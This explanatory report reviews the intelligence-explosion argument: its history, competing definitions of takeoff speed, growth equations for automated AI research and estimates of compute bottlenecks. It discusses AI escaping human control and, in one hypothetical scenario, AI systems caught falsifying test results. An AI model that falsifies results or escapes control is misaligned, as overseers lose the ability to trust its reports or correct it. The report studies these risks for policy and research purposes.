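# Intelligence Explosions and the Limits of Human Response

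## The claim and the terms needed to state it

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems speed up the building of their own successors, so that years of progress fit into months or less. It would happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, with or without human help. No such explosion has happened. People who worry about one fear many different harms, from engineered pandemics to machines that nobody can switch off, but most of these worries share the claim that there would be no time to learn from mistakes.

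People normally manage a dangerous technology by using it, watching it fail, repairing it and writing rules to prevent the same failure. Aviation is the usual example. In January 1954 a de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, broke up over the Mediterranean. The airline withdrew its Comets, made dozens of modifications without knowing the cause, and resumed flights in March. In April a second Comet broke up. This time the whole fleet stayed on the ground while engineers put a fuselage in a tank of water, repeatedly pressurised it to imitate thousands of flights, and found that the metal cracked from fatigue. A redesigned Comet entered service in 1958. The two crashes killed 56 people and the first repair was wrong, but the method worked. It could take four years because the grounded aeroplanes did not become more capable during that time.

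### The argument in four premises

The claim is that an intelligence explosion would break this cycle. It has four premises.

1. AI progress could become very fast.
2. Human response has a lag that cannot shrink to match.
3. Some failures at that level of capability are irreversible: afterwards, people no longer have the means to restore the earlier situation.
4. Smaller failures will not teach the needed lessons in time.

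If all of these hold, safeguards must work before the transition starts, because nobody will be able to fix them once it has begun.

The argument depends on comparing two lengths of time. The response lag is the time from the first sign of a danger to a countermeasure that works. The window is the time from that same sign to the point at which the failure becomes irreversible. Trial and error succeeds when the lag is shorter than the window. Fast progress shortens the window, and slow institutions limit how short the lag can be. Without irreversibility the window would never close, because people could respond late, suffer heavy losses and still recover. The premise about smaller failures concerns when the window opens. A warning shot, meaning a harmful but survivable incident that reveals the danger, might come two years before the explosion and give people two more years to respond.

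Because the argument needs all four premises, a critic has to defeat only one. Someone might grant that progress will be extremely fast and still reject the conclusion because AI will speed up the response as well. The argument is also weaker as a forecast than it can sound. If each premise had an even chance of being true and the four were independent, the chance that all of them hold would be about six per cent. The joint probability should be higher than that, because very fast progress makes it more likely that institutions fall behind and that warnings come too late. Even six per cent would be a large risk if the failure were permanent.

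### Where the idea came from

The idea that machines might surpass people is much older than the worry about correcting mistakes. Alan Turing said in 1951 that machine thinking, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes this line in a timeline of early arguments. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the statistician I. J. Good (1959) described a mechanism, observing that people could have a good enough machine design a better one. He called the result an "explosion" that might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race.

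The widely quoted version came six years later, in Good's (1965) *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That condition anticipates the later worry, because it has to hold for the first machine. But Good opens the paper by saying that human survival depends on building the machine early, so he was not raising an alarm. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

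Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted this passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and complained that Good "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences". He was speaking at a NASA-sponsored symposium, and he popularised the word "singularity". In mathematics, a singularity can be a point where a growth curve becomes vertical at a finite time. Vinge used the word more loosely, to mean a point beyond which existing models of the future stop working. He said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

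Vinge spent much of his essay arguing that the usual remedies would fail. Laws against the technology would only ensure that somebody else got it first, because the competitive advantage is so large. The trigger might surprise even the researchers, who would think they were just adjusting some parameters. To show why locking the machine up would fail, Vinge asked readers to imagine being prisoners whose jailers think a million times more slowly than they do. Each minute the jailers spent thinking would give the prisoners nearly two years. The example illustrates how slow human responses would seem to a superhumanly fast machine, but it assumes that speed, so it cannot show that such a machine is coming.

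Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for a sharper picture, which he called "Foom". *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (Barnett, 2020) describes it as a single system quickly reaching a level of competence that outstrips the world's ability to control it. The economist Robin Hanson disputed this in a long debate with Yudkowsky. He argued that machine intelligence could make the economy double within months, but he doubted that one project would pull so far ahead of all the others.

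The philosopher Nick Bostrom then tied the speed of the transition to whether people could respond. In a slow transition, he argued, governments could react and people could test slightly stronger systems one after another, which is the Comet method. In a fast one, he wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014), "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) extended the reasoning beyond runaway machines to new weapons, concentration of power, the treatment of digital minds and the governance of space. They worry that people would have to settle such matters without time for long deliberation or slow trial and error.

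### Three meanings of a fast takeoff

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. People have long disagreed about whether it will be "slow" or "fast", but much of the disagreement is about what those words mean. When Barnett asked people who argued for one or the other to be specific, he found that they often meant quite different things. He collected about a dozen definitions, three of which cover most of the debate.

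Bostrom classified takeoffs by the time between roughly human-level AI and an intelligence vastly greater than that of all humanity combined. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades to centuries. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, instead counted months, weeks or days as fast and years or decades as slow. A six-month transition is therefore moderate for Bostrom and fast for them, even if they agree on everything that would happen during it.

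The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argued that the transition would probably be gradual, proposed a different test in a 2018 essay, based on economic output. As quoted in AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, the test counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Otherwise the takeoff is fast. If output never doubles within a year, there is no takeoff to classify. Even a slow takeoff would involve much faster growth than today's, since output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 per cent a year, compared with roughly 3 per cent now.

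AI Impacts, a research group, applied the same ratio to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. It found only two apparent cases in which output doubled without first doubling over an interval four times as long. One fell between 4000 and 3000 BC. The other, for which records are sparse, coincided with the beginning of agriculture. By this test, the Industrial Revolution counts as slow. The test also has a drawback as an alarm, because AI systems could become dangerous inside a laboratory before they had much effect on output. In that case, people would learn from the statistics whether the change was fast or slow only after it was too late to respond.

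The remaining sense concerns departure from trend. A discontinuity is a single jump well above the previous trend, and Katja Grace of AI Impacts measures its size by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same gain. Barnett calls a takeoff continuous if it roughly follows what people would have expected by extrapolating from past progress. Whether a takeoff counts as continuous then depends heavily on which period they extrapolate from. Progress was much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, so an observer in 1800 who extrapolated carefully would have been badly wrong.

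None of the three senses settles whether people could respond in time. Suppose, for example, that a laboratory's systems match its human researchers in January, that people can no longer regain control once the systems are fifteen times as capable on some agreed scale, and that a government needs eighteen months after the first sign of trouble to put a working rule in place.

In one version of the scenario, the systems improve by 25 per cent a month, the same rate as the year before, with no sudden jump. In March evaluators catch them falsifying test results, and officials start work on a rule. Twelve months of improvement at this rate multiplies capability by about fifteen, and people have therefore lost control of the systems by the following January. The rule arrives that September, eight months late.

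In the other version, nothing improves until March, when a new training method makes the systems ten times as capable overnight. Evaluators catch the same falsified results. But the next improvement requires a new kind of chip, made in a factory that takes three years to build, so the rule arrives in September of the following year with eighteen months to spare. The jump is a glaring discontinuity, but the government copes because it happened to stop short of fifteen times. A jump to twenty times would have left no time to respond.

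Scott Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023) compares a smooth takeoff to the face of Mount Everest. The slope is continuous, with each point barely higher than the one a millimetre away, but it is still too steep to ski safely.

*Redefining Fast Takeoff*, an essay that grew out of a 2019 summer programme at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers the opposite possibility, a very quick transition that people nevertheless control. If the first human-level AIs are faithful simulations of people who stay loyal to humanity, then humanity itself is suddenly working much faster, and a transition of a few days might contain years of careful thought. The essay proposes measuring takeoff by how much useful safety work people can do before superintelligence arrives. This is closer to what matters than clock time, but as one reader replied, nobody knows how much work is needed,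 so nobody can tell whether a given amount is enough. People can at least measure clock time, and in what follows "fast" refers to clock time unless another sense is specified.

### Who holds the worry now

For decades the argument came mostly from a few philosophers, novelists and independent researchers. A different group took it up on September 28, 2026, when *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) appeared with 22 authors. They include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, whose research underlies much of modern machine learning, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, Microsoft's Eric Horvitz, the philosopher Hilary Greaves and the economist Anton Korinek. The paper came out of a Cambridge University programme on AI science and policy, and its authors wrote in a personal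 capacity, as Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close*.

At least five of the 22 work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft or Meta. They can see internal evidence that outsiders cannot, but their employers gain when people believe their products are about to become enormously powerful. Their signatures are good evidence that the worry has reached the people doing the research, but weaker evidence that the premises are true.

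The main reason Chan and colleagues give for writing the paper now is that AI has begun to do a large part of AI research and development. They cite Anthropic's report that the share of such work its systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. According to Dong Jing (2026), in a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, Hinton wrote a few days after the paper's publication that the idea of an intelligence explosion was old, but that many leading researchers had only recently come to believe it might happen soon.

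The paper is addressed to governments and comes close to adopting all four premises. Progress during an explosion is expected to outpace normal policymaking, while legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish. The paper also says that a loss of control could, at the extreme, end in human extinction. It is more hopeful than premise 4 about smaller failures, because it recommends that companies report incidents and indicators of automation, which makes sense only if people can still learn from the reports. Its conclusion is therefore milder: governments should prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. The paper's closing warning, "Once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close," refers to the time for preparing.

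People who plan for governments have given similar advice. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. However, views differ widely. CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, held an expert workshop on automated AI research in July 2025. Its report describes some observers who expect a rapid acceleration and others who regard the use of AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

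In their September paper, Chan and colleagues do not claim to know which group is right. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, summarised them as saying that an explosion is "far from certain"; they wrote that "there remains much uncertainty". Shortages of computing power or data could hold progress back, and so could diminishing returns to research, tasks that are hard to automate and training runs that take months. AI might also become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics, long before it does so in general, giving society more time. They judged that the productivity gains from automating AI research had not yet reached the level needed to set off an explosion, though the newest systems were probably getting close.

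## How automated AI research could speed itself up

The first premise of the argument is that AI progress could become very fast, which could happen in two ways. When AI systems take over research from people, progress might jump to a higher speed and stay there. Or each improvement might also make the next one come sooner, so that progress keeps accelerating. Even a one-time jump would be serious. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, considers AI progress that follows the same course it would have followed with human researchers, only ten times faster, so that a decade of progress arrives every year. Most of the theoretical work concerns the second possibility.

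### Once round the loop

Suppose a company's AI systems can do everything that its human researchers do. They propose changes to how the company trains its models, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results. Some of these changes improve the company's software. "Software" here means everything in an AI system apart from the chips: the network design, the training method, the data preparation, and the prompts and tools that engineers add to a finished model.

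The company can then apply the better software to its own AI researchers. If a model of the same ability now needs half as much computing power, the same chips can run twice as many copies of it. Alternatively, the company can use the freed computing power to train a more capable model. Either way, it then has more or better AI researchers working on the next improvement, without needing any new chips.

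Anthropic reported that AI systems' share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026, a figure that Chan and colleagues cite. But writing code is only one step in the loop, and as long as people have to do some of the other steps, their speed limits how fast the loop can run.

Full automation would also greatly enlarge the research workforce. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has finished training can use the same chips to run a great many copies. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. OpenAI has enough capacity to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text, such as parts of words) a day. On a test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which they count as one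 researcher's working day. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, the range is 2 million to 200 million researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands.

This estimate counts all of OpenAI's capacity, including the part that now serves customers. It also assumes that an expert-level AI will cost about as much to run as today's systems, which may not be true at first. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson point out in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the first systems to match human experts might have to think for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people until the cost came down.

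A huge number of AI researchers does not guarantee that progress will keep accelerating, because researchers find the easy improvements first and the rest take more work. Forethought illustrates this with a toy model in which all progress comes from writing papers. One AI writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them. If the one after that takes eighteen, four AIs need four and a half months. Each doubling takes 50% longer than the one before, so progress keeps slowing.

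Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later doubling takes 1.5 times as many as the last. The work still gets harder, but the staff grows faster than the difficulty, so the doublings take two months, then one and a half, then a little over one. Each takes a quarter less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. The dividing line between fizzling and exploding is where each doubling takes exactly twice as much work as the last.

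Researchers summarise this contest in one number, r, the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The loop accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1. In the toy model, r is about 0.6 in the case that fizzles and about 1.7 in the case that explodes.

An r below 1 rules out a runaway acceleration, but software could still improve very quickly for a year. Forethought calculates what happens if r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. The best AI systems were improving at roughly that rate in 2025 from better software, better chips and higher spending combined, but this improvement would start from systems that could already replace their own developers.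 If r were 3, the doublings after the first month would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

### Software, chip designs and chip factories

AI could also improve the chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three loops by what AI takes over. The numbers in the table are the paper's own very rough estimates, and the odds don't account for regulation, war or anything else people might do to slow the process.

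| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that this loop alone accelerates | Room for improvement before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | About three months to train a new model, much less to improve a finished one | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Research and design at chip companies | Months to adapt factories, many more to make the chips | 65% | A millionfold |
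| Chip production | Building and running factories, including mining and transport | Years to build a factory | 80% | A hundred-thousandfold with energy captured on Earth |

The software loop has the shortest delays but is the least certain to accelerate. In hardware, each doubling of total research effort has historically produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. The loop needs more than one to accelerate, so the margin is wide even if part of that gain came from spending on equipment. In manufacturing, if robots can build everything that a robot factory needs, twice as many robots can build twice as many new ones, and any improvement in their design makes the loop accelerate. Because the loops also reinforce one another, Davidson and colleagues estimate a 75 per cent chance that software and chip technology together would accelerate, and about 90 per cent for all three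 loops.

An explosion could still come, late and slowly, even if software progress alone can't sustain one. Davidson and colleagues describe a "bumpy" path on which software improves about a thousandfold and then stalls, after which further acceleration depends on the chip industry. People would have far more time to respond during the second part, because officials can watch a chip factory being built over several years, whereas a software explosion could happen inside existing data centres.

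Even the software loop has a delay, because training a new model takes months. Partly for this reason, Davidson and colleagues think a fast takeoff, which Bostrom defined as lasting minutes to days, is very unlikely. When they ran a model of takeoff speeds with aggressive assumptions, the transition still took months.

### The research equation

Economists have an equation for the contest between more researchers and harder problems. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995, in a study of how research drives economic growth, and most people who model automated AI research have borrowed it:

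dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Here A is the quality of the software, which for now can stand for how much research each chip supports. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how fast A is rising. L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the staff doubles the speed of progress. If λ is less than 1, doubling the staff increases the speed by less than that, because researchers duplicate one another's work. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as the software improves.

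It is easier to see what β does after dividing both sides by A, which turns the speed of progress into a percentage growth rate:

growth rate = δ·L^λ·A^(−β)

With a constant human staff, L stays the same while A rises, so the growth rate falls. People can keep software improving at a steady percentage rate only by hiring more and more researchers.

Automation removes the need to hire. Once AI does all the research, the amount of labour is the available computing power, C, multiplied by how much research each unit of it supports. In symbols, L = C·A. Putting this into the original equation gives

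dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

and the growth rate becomes δ·C^λ·A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, even if C never changes. If λ is smaller than β, the growth rate falls, and if the two are equal it stays constant. Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.5. When A doubles, the AI workforce doubles, which would by itself double the growth rate. Harder ideas divide it by about 1.4, and the net effect is a rise of about 40 per cent.

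The letter r has two meanings in this literature. Ord uses it for the whole exponent on A, which is 1 + λ − β. Chan and colleagues and Forethought use it for the returns to research effort, which in this equation is λ divided by β. This report uses p for Ord's exponent and r for the returns to research effort. In the example above, p is 1.5 and r is 2. Both cross 1 when λ equals β, so either can be used to tell whether growth accelerates, but putting an estimate of one into a formula for the other gives the wrong speed.

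### What a waiting time does to the curve

Combining δ and C^λ into a single constant k gives dA/dt = k·A^p. For example, if p is 1.5, k is 0.5 a year, and A starts at 1, the solution is A = 16/(4 − t)², where t is the time in years. The middle column of the table shows the result.

| Years from the start | Capability if improvements take effect at once | Capability if a new system arrives every six months |
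|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 16 | 6.1 |
| 3.5 | 64 | 10 |
| 4 | No finite value | 18 |

At four years the curve becomes vertical, which makes it a singularity in the mathematical sense. But the equation assumes that every improvement takes effect as soon as it is found. In practice, a company uses one system while it builds the next. Suppose this takes six months. The AI researchers do not improve during that time, so progress stays at the rate it had when the period began, and A rises by 0.25·A^1.5. It goes from 1 to 1.25 in the first six months, reaches 1.6 after the next six, and is about 18 after four years. Growth still gets faster, with A passing 90 after five years and coming close to 1,700 after six, but A never becomes infinite.

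Ord calls the time for one full turn of the loop the generation time, and he proves that whether a singularity can happen depends on it. Capability can become infinite by a finite date only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. If generations have a minimum length, only finitely many can fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite amount of capability, so the total gain is finite, however large the individual gains are.

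Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, gave an example in 1985 where the generation times do shrink fast enough. Suppose AI researchers work on speeding up the computers they run on, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years. If successive generations instead lasted a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year, and so on, their lengths would still approach zero, but their total would grow without limit and there would be no singularity.

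The size of each generation's gains has surprisingly little effect on whether a loop reaches a singularity. Ord compares two loops. In the first, the gains are huge and the nth generation lasts 1/n of some unit of time. In the second, the gains are small and dwindling, but the nth generation lasts 1/n^1.01 of that unit. Only the second loop reaches a singularity.

Generation times probably have a minimum. Some loops take only seconds, such as an agent rewriting the instructions that organise its work, but they change only a small part of the system and soon run out of improvements. Training a better base model takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips can take decades. AI could shorten many of these delays, but Ord thinks it highly unlikely that it could bring them arbitrarily close to zero. He is also not sure that anyone in the field believes capability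 would become infinite. People who use these equations expect them to fail before that point.

He expects an explosion to pass through phases instead. Suppose each generation doubles capability and at first takes a year. As AI takes over the research, the generation time falls to six months, then three, then one, and stops there because some part of the process can't be sped up. Growth accelerates throughout this phase, then settles at twelve doublings a year. It is exponential again but far steeper, with capability rising about four-thousandfold every year. Finally, the software approaches the limit of the available chips and methods, and growth levels off.

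Ord's theorem makes a literal singularity much less likely but does little to weaken the first premise. In the earlier example, a government needed eighteen months to put a working rule in place. At one generation a month, AI would go through eighteen generations in that time. Big steps between generations would also mean fewer chances for warning shots from systems of intermediate power.

### How strong the feedback might be

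Nobody has fully automated AI research, so estimates of r are based on research done by humans. Each estimate compares how fast software efficiency has improved with how fast cumulative research effort has grown. If efficiency has doubled three times while cumulative effort has doubled twice, r is 1.5.

Forethought collected estimates from several fields, most of them from the research group Epoch AI. For image recognition, the central value was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. It was 0.8 for chess programs and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard class of logic problems. Eth and Davidson raised their estimate to between 1 and 4 because efficiency figures miss some kinds of progress, such as new abilities. But the historical gains came while researchers' computing power was growing every year. To account for a fixed stock of chips, Eth and Davidson lowered the range to between 0.5 and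 2, which includes the threshold.

Chan and colleagues made the most prominent recent calculation, using figures from Ho and Whitfill (2025), who found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. These estimates are very uncertain. The 90 per cent interval extends below 1 for two of the subfields and runs from about 1.1 to 3.2 for the third, language models. Averaging the central estimates gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how long software progress now takes to halve the computing power needed for training. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times faster than today, so a year's worth of progress at the present pace would take about five weeks.

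This scenario assumes that AI has already taken over all of the research, that r stays constant, and that shortages of computing power, data or time do not slow progress. It is cautious in one respect, because it starts at today's speed and leaves out the speedup from suddenly adding millions of researchers. Forethought guessed that this addition alone might cut the doubling time from six months to one or two.

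The calculation is also generous in using a λ of 1.40. Jones's equation normally limits λ to 1, because doubling the number of researchers should at most double the work done. If λ is 1 instead and β is reduced to keep r the same, each doubling takes 82 per cent as long as the last, and the wait for a tenfold speed-up grows from 17 months to about 23. The difference hardly matters to a legislature, but it shows that the timetable depends on more than r. The generation time also matters. In the original calculation the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, while a large training run now takes three months or more. The scenario therefore works only if companies find much quicker ways to turn an idea into an improved researcher.

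Chan and colleagues list further reasons for doubt about r itself. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting people who had published papers in a field, which misses useful work in neighbouring fields. The estimates also measure how cheaply companies can train a model, but how cheaply they can run it affects the size of an AI workforce more directly. Economists have tested the equation on growth of a few per cent a year, far slower than an intelligence explosion would involve.

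Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* tries to turn such estimates into odds, giving about a 60 per cent chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. The version on the Effective Altruism Forum uses an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt to suggest what a millionfold improvement in software might mean. A company might go from 30,000 expert-level AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, to 30 million much more able ones thinking 120 times as fast. It also warns readers not to put much faith in the specific numbers.

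A weakness of all these calculations is that they treat research labour as a single quantity, so enough mediocre researchers can replace any brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore divides progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, how much work a given amount of computing power does on those tasks.

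In Tadepalli's model, an explosion needs both capability and efficiency to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster while the project waits for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of task, but the project has to spread the same chips over all of them. A return above 1 again meets the condition for each. Using recent data, Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). When he drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws. He says this is not the probability of an explosion, since the ranges reflect patchy published evidence. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the draws, and published estimates also disagree most about it, by a factor of more than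 ten.

A more direct approach is to let an AI system improve its own method of improvement and see whether it then makes larger gains. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of such work, describes two experiments that tested this from a common starting point. The first used MetaRSI-v1, a system that revises its own procedures for updating a model and the tools around it. In the second round of improvement, the revised version gained 7.2 points and the unrevised one gained 4.9. Over five rounds they gained 26.2 and 20.7 points, though the gain per round shrank for both. The second experiment used AIDE², which improves AI research agents. An agent it discovered was no better at improving agents than the original program, with final scores of about 0.780 and 0.782.

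So at least one system has become better at improving things, but neither experiment shows an accelerating loop. Shrinking gains would not rule one out, because whether gains shrink may depend on the scale used to measure them. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress looks roughly linear in Elo ratings, the usual measure of a player's strength, but is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a given opponent.

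Even better measurements could not show whether growth will end in a singularity, according to Ord's analysis, because that depends on the whole future relationship between capability and progress, which no finite stretch of data can reveal. Monthly growth of 10 per cent, then 20, then 30 would be dramatic, for example, but it would not lead to a singularity if the pattern continued. When r is near the threshold, a small error in estimating it can change the prediction from a loop that fades to one that takes off. The central estimates from Chan and colleagues and from Tadepalli are both fairly near the threshold, and they make acceleration after full automation roughly as likely as not on present evidence. Ord suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times, which would at least show how long each cycle of the loop takes.

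### Jumps that need no feedback

AI could also advance suddenly without improving itself. This could happen if a discovery came when a large stock of chips was already available, a situation that writers on takeoff call a hardware overhang. Suppose the first expert-level AI researcher needs a thousand times as much computing power to run as today's systems. By Chan and colleagues' arithmetic, OpenAI's present capacity would support about 20,000 of them. If somebody then found a way to cut the computing power needed by a factor of thirty, the company could run 600,000 as soon as it had installed the new software. It would be using chips it had already bought for other purposes, and the later the discovery came, the more chips it would have.

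Smaller gains of this kind have already happened. Davidson and colleagues cite Epoch AI's estimates that some improvements to finished models had the same effect as training with five to thirty times more computing power. Engineers could make and test some of these improvements in a day. But the gains were on particular kinds of task, and none turned an ordinary model into an expert researcher.

The other way is for researchers to discover how to give AI a skill it lacks. An AI system might be superhuman at most of the skills that research requires and still be of limited use because it cannot, say, keep learning from its work as a person does. Supplying the missing skill could have a large effect because research tasks depend on one another, so the few that AI cannot do hold back all the rest. On the central assumptions of Tadepalli's model, halving the share of tasks that only people can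 do raises the upper limit on research output about sixfold. Cutting the share from 10 per cent to 1 per cent raises it more than three hundredfold, although a company would need enormous computing power to get close to that limit.

Neither route would produce an intelligence explosion by itself, because progress could return to its old pace after the jump. But a jump could complete the automation of research and so start the feedback loop at full strength. A jump would also give less warning than a feedback loop, which speeds up over several generations that people can in principle watch getting shorter. Before a missing ingredient is found, measurements may show only ordinary progress.

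## Limits on the speed-up and what has been measured

The growth equation includes only research labour, so under it a company that doubles its AI workforce doubles its research effort. But researchers also have to test their ideas, which in AI usually means training a model on scarce chips. A software explosion would multiply the researchers while the stock of chips stayed the same. People who study the first premise disagree most about whether progress would then accelerate or be held back by a shortage of computing time.

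### Researchers and experiments

Suppose a laboratory with ten researchers and enough chips for ten experiments a week hires ninety more researchers but buys no more chips. Output will hardly rise if the new researchers can only wait their turn to use the chips, but it may rise a great deal if they can design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop the hopeless ones early.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to describe where a workplace falls between these extremes. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If researchers' pay rises by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing and laboratories respond by using 2 per cent more computing per researcher, σ is 2.

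When σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but when it is below 1, the scarce input caps output. Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) calculates these caps, giving labour and computing equal weight. The table shows how much faster than today software could improve on a fixed stock of chips, no matter how many researchers a company added or how clever they were.

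| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Fastest possible software progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | 100 times |
| 0.91 | 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | No ceiling |

Estimates of the elasticity of substitution in the wider economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87, and one estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. If AI research had a similar elasticity, software progress could never reach six times its present speed, and it would slow down again as ideas became harder to find.

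Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ for AI research. They collected 27 yearly observations of staff, wages and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A laboratory that minimizes its research costs will use more computing per researcher as computing gets cheaper relative to wages, and σ can be estimated from the size of that shift.

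One of the two versions of the analysis used the raw amount of computing for research. Computing became much cheaper relative to staff, the laboratories used far more of it per employee, and the estimate of σ was 2.58. On this estimate, a shortage of chips would not prevent an explosion as long as r, the returns to research effort, is above 1.

In their other estimate, Whitfill and Wu counted how many experiments a laboratory could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as they would if staff could not replace them. The estimate of σ was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. An explosion would then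 require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible. If ideas did get easier to find in this way, a fixed human staff could also set off an explosion.

Neither estimate is very reliable. Nobody outside the laboratories knew how much computing they devoted to research, so Whitfill and Wu took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and every year. This practically assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate is sensitive to how the price of computing is calculated. When they used a different method, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the dividing line. Davidson's formula would then give a ceiling of roughly 300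 times today's speed.

Even a σ of 1 would make an explosion harder. There would be no ceiling, but the extra labour would count only in proportion to labour's share of the research effort. If computing made up two-thirds of that effort, r would have to exceed 3 for progress to accelerate. The central estimates of r for three subfields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9.

Davidson gives several reasons to expect a higher σ in AI research than in a factory. Economists have usually estimated σ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas an explosion would multiply the labour by many thousands. They also measured the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at the company.

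He also points out that if better software halves the computing needed for a model of a given ability, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the frontier matter, and better software does not increase their number. Davidson replies that the world's capacity for such experiments has shrunk over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. He thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, so that chips would hardly constrain the early stages of an explosion but could well constrain the later ones. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could achieve the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training computing within a year.

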